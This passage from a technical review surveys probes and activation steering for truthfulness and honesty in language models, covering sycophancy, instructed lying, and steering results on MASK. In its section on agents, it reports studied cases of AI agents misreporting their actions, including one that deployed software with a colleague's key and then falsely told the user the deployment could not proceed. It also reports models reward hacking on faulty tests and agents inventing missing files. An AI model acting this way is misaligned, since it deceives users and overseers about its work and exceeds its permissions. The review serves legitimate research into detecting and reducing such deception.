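The result depended heavily on the model. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low threshold. But the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that some of the older failures were due to the models rather than the probes.

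A probe that fails on negated statements may only detect whether two things are associated, such as Paris and France. A steering vector built from that probe's direction could then strengthen familiar associations even when they are false.

The choice of layer also matters. To choose one, the researchers divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, and looked for the layer where this ratio was highest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at the same middle layer across topics. In Llama-2-7B, it had a clear peak only for Spanish–English translations. Anyone who uses one fixed layer for every subject, especially in an older model, could therefore conclude that there is no truth direction when they have only chosen a poor layer.

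For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on compound ones, generally better on those joined by "and" than on those joined by "or". The paper reports that the probes also transferred to question answering, including MMLU and TriviaQA, which seems to conflict with Azizian and colleagues' findings.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. One set of probes learned from a broad collection of clear facts, the other from a model's successes and failures on a single task. TriviaQA is also one of the general-knowledge sets that transferred reasonably well for Azizian and colleagues. And a probe that does better than guessing can still do much worse than one made for the task.

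It is also hard to infer steering results from probes. Llama-2-7B did worst in the negation tests, but it is the closest of these models to LLaMA-7B, on which ITI helped in almost every category. The difference may be due to ITI taking its directions from a wide mixture of questions and from 48 selected attention heads. Steering may also work without a direction that detects truth consistently.

### Five kinds of truth

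*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can have both a general truth direction and directions that work in only one domain, as well as some that several domains share.

They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
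- **Fictional:** Peter Pan can fly.
- **Ethical:** whether a described action is wrong.

Ying and colleagues added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question neutrally, then asked it again after a user with impressive credentials had suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the other dataset, which they called expectation-inverted, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected falsehoods, so true statements counted as lies. They also used existing tests in which a model deceives someone to reach a goal, for example by concealing insider trading.

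In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, these probes scored only about 0.55, close to chance. The labels partly explain the expectation-inverted result, because a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank those examples backwards. The result on sycophantic lies is more troubling, because the model abandons an answer it would otherwise give and the probe barely detects it.

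Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. This shows that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on one domain often miss it, but finding it may still require examples from the domain in question. Azizian and colleagues came closer to testing a new subject by leaving the target task out of training, and their general probe fell short.

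Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, but activations hardly vary along most of the 8,192 dimensions in this model. They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, which records how the activations vary together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

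Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarities like those in Azizian and colleagues' paper can therefore understate how alike two probes are in practice.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data (a probe scores an activation by multiplying it by $w$). If probe B is almost always right in its own domain and probe A gives nearly the same scores there, A must do well too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so although it explains well why transfer succeeds or fails, it can't be used to predict failure in a domain without labelled data.

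The models seem to have come to represent sycophancy less like the other kinds of truth during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar drop, though only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes more strongly.

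To find directions of different generality, they trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction $v$ (scaled to length one) from every activation and trained another probe on what was left:

$$x \leftarrow x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

Repeating this gave a series of general directions. Ying and colleagues removed these, along with directions that only some domains shared, and then trained probes on one domain at a time. The resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. In a separate analysis, erasing one kind of truth from the activations left the other probes accurate in their own domains but disrupted some of their transfer to other domains. The pattern fitted a model in which most directions work in three to six domains and few work in only one or in all of them.

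### Good detection, poor steering

A direction that detects falsehoods in every domain sounds like the ideal steering vector. Ying and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$, taken from another question with the same type of answer, so that a person's name competed with another person's name. Then they added a fixed vector at layer 15 and measured how much this changed

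$$\log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

Directions specific to one domain raised the difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which worked best as a detector across domains, lowered it by 0.07, making the model slightly worse at favouring the right answer.

These effects are small. If the two answers started out equally likely, a change of +0.05 would raise the probability of the right one from 50% to 51.2%, and a change of −0.07 would lower it to 48.3%. The paper tested one intervention strength at one layer and gives no results for random directions, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A stronger intervention might have larger effects, whether helpful or harmful.

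The experiment also doesn't prove that specific directions are better in general. All the test questions were factual, and many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A more cautious conclusion is that a direction should match the subject and the kind of falsehood. The next section covers whether a sycophancy direction works better against sycophancy.

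The specific directions that worked best mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the right one almost unchanged. The general direction raised both, but raised the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes. This is possible but hard to reconcile with their method, because they removed the general directions before looking for specific ones. The specific directions they found are therefore at right angles to the general ones and cannot add up to them.

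A simpler explanation is that steering requires more of a direction than detection does. Detection only requires that activations for true and false statements differ along the direction. Steering also requires that the later layers favour the true answer when activations are pushed along it, which the gradient in the earlier argument about margins measures. ITI's probe directions showed the same gap between detection and steering on TruthfulQA. Knowing that a probe transfers to medicine or law is therefore a poor substitute for testing the intervention there.

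The effect also depended on what the model favoured beforehand. Ying and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the unmodified model preferred the correct answer:

| Questions | Specific directions | General direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenth with the lowest preference for the right answer | about 0 | about 0 |
| Tenth with the highest preference for the right answer | about +0.10 | about −0.11 |

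In the lowest group, where the model favoured the wrong answer, steering made almost no difference. The specific directions helped most where the model already favoured the right answer. If the right answer already had a 95% chance against the wrong one, a gain of 0.10 would raise that only to about 95.5%.

This goes against the simple assumption that a vector shifts the log-odds equally for every question. It also suggests that the vector may be poor at correcting mistakes, since its effect was largest where there were none to correct. The result could explain some differences between subjects. A model is usually more confident in subjects it knows well, so the same vector could have a larger effect on well-known geography than on obscure law, even if both subjects used the same truth direction.

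The pattern is not universal, because ITI turned 243 false answers into true ones. ITI intervened much more strongly, at 48 attention heads and at every token of the answer, and it could succeed by making the model more cautious, which the SimpleQA test did not reward. SimpleQA's wrong answers were also easy to reject because they came from unrelated questions, and the model preferred the right answer about nine times out of ten. Popular misconceptions are much harder to reject, so the same experiment with TruthfulQA's false answers could produce a different result.

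## Does it also reduce lies told on purpose or under pressure?

An honesty vector can greatly reduce lying when a prompt pushes the model to lie. There is less evidence that it reduces false reports an agent writes without being told to deceive, and less still that it reduces sycophancy. Its effect depends largely on why the model gives the false answer.

### Three reasons for the same false answer

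Suppose a model replies that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have learned the wrong city. It may have learned that the answer is Canberra, but switched because the user seemed sure about Sydney. Or its system prompt may contain an instruction to mislead tourists. The reply is the same in all three cases, but an intervention would have to change something different in each case to correct it.

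A simple model shows why. Let $b$ be the log-odds of the true answer over the false one when the prompt is neutral, and let $p$ be how far the pressure in a prompt pushes towards the false answer. Under pressure, the log-odds become

$$b - p$$

If the model has a false belief, $b$ is negative and removing the pressure does not help. If it lies, $b$ is positive but $p$ is larger. With $b = 2$ and $p = 3$, the chance of the true answer falls from 88% to 27%. An intervention that halved $p$ would raise it to 62% without giving the model any new facts. A fixed vector might well reduce $p$ in this way when the model is instructed to lie.

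Sycophancy is harder to reduce because a user who disagrees may be right, and a model that discounts everything users say will also reject good corrections. The user's claim may also change what the model represents as true, in which case the sycophantic answer is not strictly a lie. That would fit Ying and colleagues' finding that probes for other kinds of truth barely detected sycophantic lies.

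### Lying under instructions

The MASK benchmark counts a reply as a lie when the model, under pressure, contradicts the answer it gives to a neutral question. It has six kinds of scenario: known facts, facts provided in the prompt, disinformation, statistics, continuations of a text, and doubling down on a falsehood about a known fact. An evasive reply doesn't contradict the model's belief, so a vector can raise the honesty score by making the model either more truthful or more evasive.

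*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested a single honesty direction on MASK. To find it, the researchers wrote 90 scenarios, such as a user claiming that Einstein failed maths, and had the model answer each one under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. They then trained a classifier to separate the average activations of the two answers. They applied the resulting direction in three ways: as a fixed vector, and through two rules that change only the tokens that look dishonest. These are the MASK honesty scores:

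| Method | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 53.6 | 63.2 |
| Fixed vector | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Selective, moved to a target value | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Selective, mirrored across a boundary | 75.5 | 76.0 |

On Llama, the best method removed about 60% of the lies. The Qwen replication, which used a direction found in Qwen itself, gained 13 to 16 points, compared with 22 to 28 for Llama. Qwen's gains were also smaller in log-odds (0.6 to 0.8, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 for Llama), so its higher starting score does not explain the difference.

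The gains were largest on known and provided facts and smaller on statistics. An earlier version of the paper gives figures for four of the six scenarios on Llama:

| Scenario | No steering (%) | Steered (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | 39 | 78 | +39 | 1.7 |
| Provided facts | 39 | 65 | +26 | 1.1 |
| Continuations | 55 | 63 | +8 | 0.3 |
| Statistics | 36 | 41 | +5 | 0.2 |

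Disinformation and statistics started only 3 points apart, so the choice of scale cannot explain the difference between their gains. If MASK's 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the six scenarios, a 5-point gain on one scenario could easily be chance, but a 34-point gap between two gains could not. This is some of the clearest evidence that an honesty vector works much better on some lies than on others.

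The researchers' explanation is that statistics and continuations look least like the examples used to build the vector. This is plausible, although 10 of the 90 training scenarios dealt with study quality and statistical claims.

These figures come from the earlier version, in which steering raised Llama's total score from 51.4% to between 58.0% and 65.3%, compared with 75.5% to 81.2% in the later one. Both versions used the same model and benchmark, so the size of the gain presumably depends on details of the set-up. The breakdown is therefore a better guide to which kinds of lies steering reduces than to how much it reduces them.

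MASK also has a stricter score, which counts a model as honest only if it stays honest under ten different prompts that pressure it to lie. Steering raised this score too, but not to the level of the ordinary one, so a vector that stops a lie under one wording may still fail under another.

In a separate test with 40 questions, a malicious system prompt ordered Llama to deceive the user, and a language model judge scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. Answers averaged 11 under the malicious prompt and 92 under an honest one. One of the selective rules raised the malicious-prompt score to 84 when it could change tokens in both the prompt and the answer, but only to 70 when it could change only those in the answer. For the fixed vector, the difference was small (88 and 86). Part of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the order to deceive while the model processes it, which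 would not help with ordinary mistakes.

### Lies that serve the model's own goal

In all these tests, something in the prompt pressures the model to lie. The later version of the paper also includes a test with the social game Among Us, in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates, to win. Language models played every role, and the researchers steered only the impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one selective rule and to 80% with the other.

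The win rate is an indirect measure of honesty, because an impostor that plays badly also loses. The rule behind the 95% figure lowered Llama's scores on general capability tests, while the rule behind the 80% figure mostly preserved them, so some of the extra 15 points could come from worse play. Steering the impostors along a random direction would help show how much.

The same direction also worked on models after further training. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, Llama scored 46.2% on MASK, and the direction from the original model raised this to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the rule. In another test, developers had trained models to have a hidden habit and deny it. An AI investigator that could steer them towards honesty discovered the habit about 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% using the honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark. Fine-tuning apparently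 left most of the honesty direction in place, at least in this family of models.

### False reports by an agent

An agent can also lie about its own actions. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, gave language model agents simulated office tasks and compared their final reports with a log of what they had done. In one episode, an agent deployed software using a colleague's personal key, then asked for permission as if it had not yet done so. When the request failed, it told the user that the deployment could not go ahead. Its context contained everything it needed for a true report, so the false statement did not come from a false belief.

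They built the honesty direction from situations in which the same agent could go either way. For each episode $e$, they sampled many reports from exactly the same point, sorted them into honest reports $W$ and false ones $U$, and subtracted the average activations:

$$d(e) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{r \in W} \bar h(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r \in U} \bar h(r)$$

Here $\bar h(r)$ is the mean activation over report $r$. The task and everything the agent had done so far are identical in both groups, so they cancel out. Averaging over 87 episodes gave the direction, which Fayyazi and colleagues added at five layers while the agent Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote new reports. They tested it on episodes in which the agent had asked for permission after the fact:

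| Comparison | Episodes | False reports (%) | False to not false | Not false to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering → honesty direction | 110 | 71 → 44 | 30 | 9 |
| Random direction → honesty direction | 110 | 67 → 45 | 30 | 11 |
| No steering → honesty direction, new episodes | 196 | 77 → 52 | 47 | 11 |

The random direction on its own did almost nothing (71% to 69%), so the effect is specific to the honesty direction. The percentages leave out episodes in which the agent wrote no report. Judging by the flips, they cover only about 80 of the 110 pairs in each of the upper two rows and about 145 of the 196 in the last. These estimates give a reduction of 27 ± 15 points in the first test and 25 ± 10 points in the replication.

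The honesty direction reduced false reports, but the size of the reduction depends on how missing reports are counted, because it also made them more common. The agent wrote a report in 80% of episodes with the honesty direction, compared with 96% with the random direction. If every missing report is counted as harmless, false reports fell from 62% to 36% of all 110 episodes. If every report missing under the honesty direction is instead counted as a lie, and those missing under the random direction are still counted as harmless, the rate still fell from 62% to 56%.

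The nine reports that became false are weak evidence of harm, because chance alone could produce that many. The agent sampled its text at random, and in a preliminary test at an eighth of the strength, where steering had no net effect, 10 reports improved and 11 got worse.

Other results show that the method has limits. Steering strengths of 1 and 2 had no effect, 4 and 6 had little, and only 8 had a large one, while anything stronger made the reports incoherent. Even at 8, Fayyazi and colleagues print an example that is garbled in places, and they describe this as typical of that strength. In the replication, false reports fell by 25 percentage points, but honest disclosures rose by only 13, from 11% to 24%. Many of the reports that were no longer false must therefore have omitted or glossed over what the agent had done instead of disclosing it.

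Steering only the agent's private reasoning worked about as well as steering the reasoning and the report together (79% to 56%), while steering only the report made the agent repeat itself. Steering may come too late if it begins when the agent starts writing to the user.

Steering against the directions that best predicted false reports did not prevent them. One classifier predicted lies with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88, but steering against it left the rate of false reports at about 80%, and the strongest steering raised it from 73% to 84%. The classifier's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the honesty direction. ITI and Ying and colleagues had already found the same gap between detection and steering on factual questions, so this result suggests the gap is not confined to them.

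The direction also did not reduce other kinds of false report by the same agent. In longer episodes, where the agent rarely asked for permission afterwards and lied in other ways, the false-report rate rose from 48% to 60% with the same direction. In a test planned in advance, the rate per unauthorised action went from 29% to 34%, which is no evidence of a benefit. A new direction built from those episodes didn't help either. These results all come from one model, so it is unclear how many agents tell a kind of lie that a single direction can reduce.

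### Cheating and declining to cheat

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built their vector from a similar contrast. They studied reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, then compared the moments when its reasoning turned to cheating with the moments when it refused to cheat.

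The contrast matters because moments of cheating and refusing are partly alike. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35 when each was measured against the rest of the model's reasoning. Both kinds of moment tend to occur just before the model acts, so a vector built from cheating alone would partly push against acting at all. Subtracting one direction from the other removes that shared part.

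Meek and colleagues report that vectors from programming tasks also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. This is encouraging for transfer between domains, but less hacking does not by itself mean less lying, because a model can cheat openly or lie without cheating.

### A score that subtracts the damage

Most of these scores would not reveal whether a vector also changes answers unrelated to honesty. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) proposes a score that does. Its method is closely related to activation steering, but instead of adding a vector, it learns an adjustable rotation and rescaling of some of the model's weight matrices. The method is trained on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest.

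The test is a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values, such as whether a white lie to avoid blame is acceptable. Clark added 40 control questions on mathematics and arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour, whose answers should not change. The score, called Steering F1, starts from the net share of honesty questions that flip in the intended direction:

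$$\text{net} = \max(0,\ \text{correct flips} - \text{wrong flips})$$

A method that spoils more answers than it repairs therefore scores zero. The score then combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$P = \frac{\text{net}}{\text{net} + \text{arbitrary flips}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{net}}{\text{target questions}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Clark also weights each flip by how confident the model was beforehand and applies a further penalty based on probability. On Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, the results were:

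| Method | Intended flips (%) | Wrong flips (%) | Control answers flipped (%) | Steering F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 | 31.2 |
| Simple prompt | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Adding a steering vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A more carefully engineered prompt scored 13.0. AntiPaSTO did clearly better on this score and moved very few honesty answers in the wrong direction. But it also flipped nearly half of the control answers, a higher rate than on the questions it was supposed to change.

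The weighting also increases AntiPaSTO's advantage. With unweighted percentages, the formula gives about 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for the simple prompt, so the advantage shrinks from sevenfold to a little over twofold. Other studies should also subtract wrong flips, but preferably after reporting the raw rates, which Clark gives alongside the score. A single score, like an average, can hide a large side effect.

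In a larger model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, steering was again hardly specific to honesty. Moving from full steering towards dishonesty to full steering towards honesty shifted the log-odds of the honest answer by 0.8, but it shifted the arbitrary preferences by 1.6 and the mathematics answers by 1.0. A simple prompt to be honest gave this model the same honesty score as a simple prompt to be dishonest, so steering did have an effect that prompting did not.

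The results also varied widely between models. With default settings, the score ranged from 38.7 on a 270-million-parameter Gemma to 5.5 on a 4-billion-parameter one. After a search for better settings, Gemma-3-12B reached 43.9, while Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4. The dilemmas test which action a model endorses, and a model that rejects white lies when answering a dilemma might still tell one.

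### Is there a usable sycophancy direction?

Ying and colleagues' sycophancy direction made a model slightly worse at factual questions, but it might still reduce sycophancy. In an early test, subtracting Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers only slightly less likely.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) checked whether such a direction exists in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered trivia questions and then faced pushback, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that everyone else disagreed. The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. Aamir and Bin Adil then searched the activations just before the second reply for a direction that separated giving in from holding firm.

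In a pilot with 52 replies from 13 questions, they found a direction that separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. But Qwen's activations have 1,536 dimensions, and with so few examples some direction will separate almost any two groups. When they left out all the replies to one question, built the direction from the rest and tested it on the omitted question, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

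With more data, the best result on new questions was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, far below the preset minimum of 0.70 for a usable direction. Shuffled labels gave results nearly as good. The procedure itself was not at fault, because it perfectly separated prompts that contained pushback from those that didn't.

This is good evidence against a strong signal at that point in these two models. It is weaker evidence against steering, which Aamir and Bin Adil did not try because the direction had failed their detection test. A direction that detects poorly might still steer, since success at one often doesn't match success at the other, although they treat detection as a prerequisite. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

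They also describe more favourable results by others. Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model, but could reduce it only by steering a few attention heads in the middle layers. Kelkar and colleagues used vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas, which reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector aimed directly at it. Sycophancy may therefore be steerable even if it has no single clean direction of its own in the residual stream.

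How often a model gives up a correct answer also depends on the kind of pressure. Qwen did so more often after a simple expression of doubt (49.7%) than after an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama did so more often after an emotional appeal (52.4%) than after simple doubt (37.8%). A test that uses only one kind of pressure could make the same intervention look valuable on one model and nearly pointless on the other.

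### Less sycophancy or less listening?

An intervention can also reduce sycophancy by making the model stubborn. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much sycophancy occurs when a model learns from the prompt in the ordinary way but gives the user's claim too much weight. They attributed the same false claim to different sources and found that models followed an apparently reliable source far more often than the user. Models also behaved much the same whether they expected the user or only an independent grader to see their answer. This counts against the idea that models knowingly say something false to please the user, although a habit learned from seeking approval could persist when the user is not watching.

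They then measured how often models accepted claims from the user and from a source that the prompt called reliable. Half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so accepting those was an improvement. Claude Opus 5 followed the user in 21% of cases and the reliable source in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them in 78% and 98%. Because Opus rarely accepted claims even from the reliable source, its lower rate with users doesn't by itself show that it did better.

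Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts and activation steering on two open models, and larger drops in following the user came with larger drops in following reliable sources (a correlation of 0.90). That figure combines both kinds of method, so it does not show how bad the trade-off is for steering alone.

The trade-off may be avoidable, since Aamir and Bin Adil report that Kelkar and colleagues' persona vectors preserved accuracy when the user was right. A fair test of an anti-sycophancy vector needs separate scores for cases where the user pushes a wrong answer and cases where the user offers a correct one.

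## Where does it do harm, and how can the average hide it?

Honesty interventions turn some good answers into bad ones. They can also raise a truth score by making a model say less, and they change behaviour unrelated to honesty. An average can hide all of this because gains outweigh the losses or because the test covers only the behaviour the intervention targets.

### Honest runs that turned dishonest

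Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tested agents built on Qwen3-14B with tasks that they could not complete properly, for example because a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for instance by inventing the file. The test set contained 250 runs in which the unsteered agent was honest and 250 in which it deceived the user.

They steered only the runs that looked likely to end in deception. Before the agent had committed to being honest or deceptive, a detector compared its activations with those from earlier honest and deceptive runs, and flagged 264 of the 500 runs. They added an honesty vector, built from the average difference between honest and deceptive training runs, at every layer in the flagged runs.

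The honest share of all 500 runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. But among the 48 honest runs that the detector flagged, only 35 stayed honest. The two figures fit together like this:

| Without steering | Runs | Honest with it | Deceptive with it | Invalid with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, not flagged | 202 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, flagged | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Deceptive, flagged | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
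| Deceptive, not flagged | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 358 | 135 | 7 |

Steering spoiled 13 honest runs in the experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues. That is 2.6% of all runs and 5.2% of honest runs, but 27% of the honest runs that were steered (95% interval roughly 17% to 41%). The 27% figure is the best guide to how the vector affects an honest agent. Overall losses stayed low because the detector did not trigger steering in 202 honest runs.

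Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the agent deceives people in the first place. The method made 48.4% of all deceptive runs honest and 5.2% of all honest runs deceptive. If the unsteered agent deceives the user in a share $q$ of its runs, the honest share changes by

$$0.484\,q - 0.052\,(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$, the value in the test, this equals the reported gain of 21.6 points. It is negative when $q$ is below about 0.1. If the same rates applied to an agent that deceived users in one run out of twenty, the intervention would make it less honest on average, by 2.5 points. As in the earlier example with 1,000 questions, a different mix of cases can reverse the sign of the average.

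### Regression to the mean

When outcomes are partly random, sorting runs by their first results creates the false gains and losses described earlier. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Its size is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the chance that the unmodified model answers a question correctly, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over questions. In a second run of the same model, the share of right answers that are right again and the share of wrong answers that become right are

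$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{1-\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.3 for the other half. The model gets 60% right in each run, but in the second run it keeps only 75% of its right answers and corrects 37.5% of its wrong ones. If a researcher had switched on an intervention with no effect before the second run, they could easily conclude that it corrects over a third of wrong answers and spoils a quarter of right ones.

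The same noise creates a false trend when someone plots each question's gain against its baseline score. With no real effect, the slope is

$$-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\sigma^2_{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of $p$ between questions, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the average variance that comes from sampling the answers. In the example, the slope is −0.63 with one answer per question and −0.14 with ten. (The link that Ying and colleagues found between a model's initial confidence and the effect of steering is not an artefact of this kind, because they measured probabilities directly.)

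The remedy, a second baseline run, works even better if the researcher swaps the two runs' roles (sorting and comparison) and averages the results.

Li, Guo and colleagues do not report a second unsteered run. Their agent always picked the most probable token, so a rerun would probably have repeated most outcomes, although small numerical differences could grow over up to 30 turns. These differences are unlikely to explain 121 repaired runs, but they could explain some of the 13 losses.

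The balanced test set creates a related problem because choosing 250 honest and 250 dishonest runs fixes the baseline at 50%, whatever the agent's usual rate of honesty on these tasks. If the usual rate is higher, rerunning the tasks without steering would tend to raise the measured rate towards it.

### Disturbance that looks like truth

Greedy decoding removes most of this randomness. But any disturbance can still seem to help on questions the model got wrong and hurt on those it got right, because wrong answers can't get worse and right answers can't improve.

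Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found an effect in Qwen3-1.7B that looks like pure disturbance. He trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, then pushed the activations along the probe's direction just before the answer began. He tested this on 30 questions the model normally got right and 30 it normally got wrong.

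The largest push in either direction made 17% to 20% of the right answers wrong and corrected 17% of the wrong ones. A push along a genuine truth direction should correct answers one way and spoil them the other way. Across all strengths tested, only 10 of the 30 wrong answers were ever corrected, and one of them was corrected at every strength in both directions. On inspection, these 10 were cases where the model had only narrowly missed the right answer or had hedged about something it knew.

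On these 60 questions, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, although about one answer in six changed. The same push would look like an improvement on a harder test, such as the full set of 784 questions, which has 235 right answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. At the same rates, it would fix about 67 wrong answers and spoil about 39 to 47 right ones. That is a net gain of roughly 3 percentage points, whether the push pointed towards correctness or away from it.

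Kazei notes that this conflicts with the results for ITI but doesn't resolve the conflict. The methods differ a lot, since he pushed only once per answer and along a single direction. Generic disturbance can't explain ITI's average gain, because pushing along random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's truth score.

It might explain some of the 56 true answers that ITI spoiled, though. With a random direction, the truth score rose from 31.6% to 32.3%, but Li and colleagues do not report how many answers changed in each direction. A random push could have spoiled nearly as many answers as ITI did and repaired slightly more than it spoiled. Some of the 56 are grading errors. For example, the grader marked as false an accurate statement of when and where the singer Avril Lavigne was born.

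*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which studies steering that flips a model's yes-or-no answers, offers a way to make this control more reliable without extra runs. For each example, the paper compares the real steering direction with a new random one at right angles to it, so the control averages over many random directions.

### Making a model admit ignorance

Kazei also pushed the model towards admitting that it did not know the answer. This sounds like a safe kind of honesty, since it adds no new claims. These are the results for 30 questions that the model normally got wrong and 30 that it got right, with the size of the push given relative to the typical length of the activation:

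| Size of push | Wrong answers that became refusals (%) | Right answers still right (%) | Right answers that became wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 87 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 57 | 30 |
| 1.8 | 30 | 53 | 33 |

At 0.9, the push turned 30% of the wrong answers into refusals but spoiled 43% of the right ones, mostly by turning them into false answers rather than refusals. On questions it normally got wrong, the model nearly always began with "As", the first word of its usual refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff"), but then often answered anyway. Forcing it to begin with "As", without changing its activations, had about the same effect on wrong answers.

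Pushes of the same size in random directions turned at most 13% of wrong answers into refusals, so the effect is specific to the direction of the push. But a test that covered only questions the model gets wrong would show none of the damage. With 30 questions in each group, the exact rates are uncertain.

### Why evasive answers count as true

Lin and colleagues count an evasive answer as true because it contains no false statement. They do this even when the model in some sense knows the right answer, because it would be hard to establish systematically whether it does. The rule makes sense when a false statement does more harm than silence, but it lets a model raise its score by saying less.

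ITI's results for Vicuna show how much this can matter. While the true share rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, the combined score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the true share gives the informative share:

$$\frac{51.5}{55.6} \approx 93\% \quad\text{without ITI, and}\quad \frac{74.0}{88.6} \approx 84\% \quad\text{with it}$$

Uninformative answers therefore rose from about 7% to 16% of the total. If all of them counted as true, this increase accounts for about 9 of the 33 points the truth score gained. The remaining 24 points are still a large improvement.

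Li and colleagues found that this gets worse as the intervention gets stronger, with LLaMA-7B answering "I have no comment" more often. They suggest raising the strength only if users are extremely cautious about false replies. They also tried a version of ITI that selects individual activations instead of whole attention heads. It answered truthfully 55.3% of the time, against 45.1% for the standard version, but by the same calculation only 71% of its answers were informative, compared with 94%.

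### The trouble with multiplying two averages

The combined score is meant to expose evasive answers, but it can be misleadingly high. If half of a model's answers are true but uninformative and the other half are informative but false, the score is 50% × 50% = 25%, even though no answer is both true and informative.

The share of answers that are both true ($T$) and informative ($I$) is

$$P(T \text{ and } I) = P(T)\,P(I) + \mathrm{Cov}(T, I)$$

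The covariance is negative when uninformative answers are true more often than informative ones. This is normal on TruthfulQA, so the product is usually too high.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, 58% of GPT-3's answers were true and 63% were informative when the prompt encouraged truthfulness. Multiplying these rates gives 37%, but only 21% of the answers were both true and informative. For the human participant, the product and the actual share were both 87%, because nearly all of the answers were true and informative.

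If only the two averages are available, the share that is both lies between

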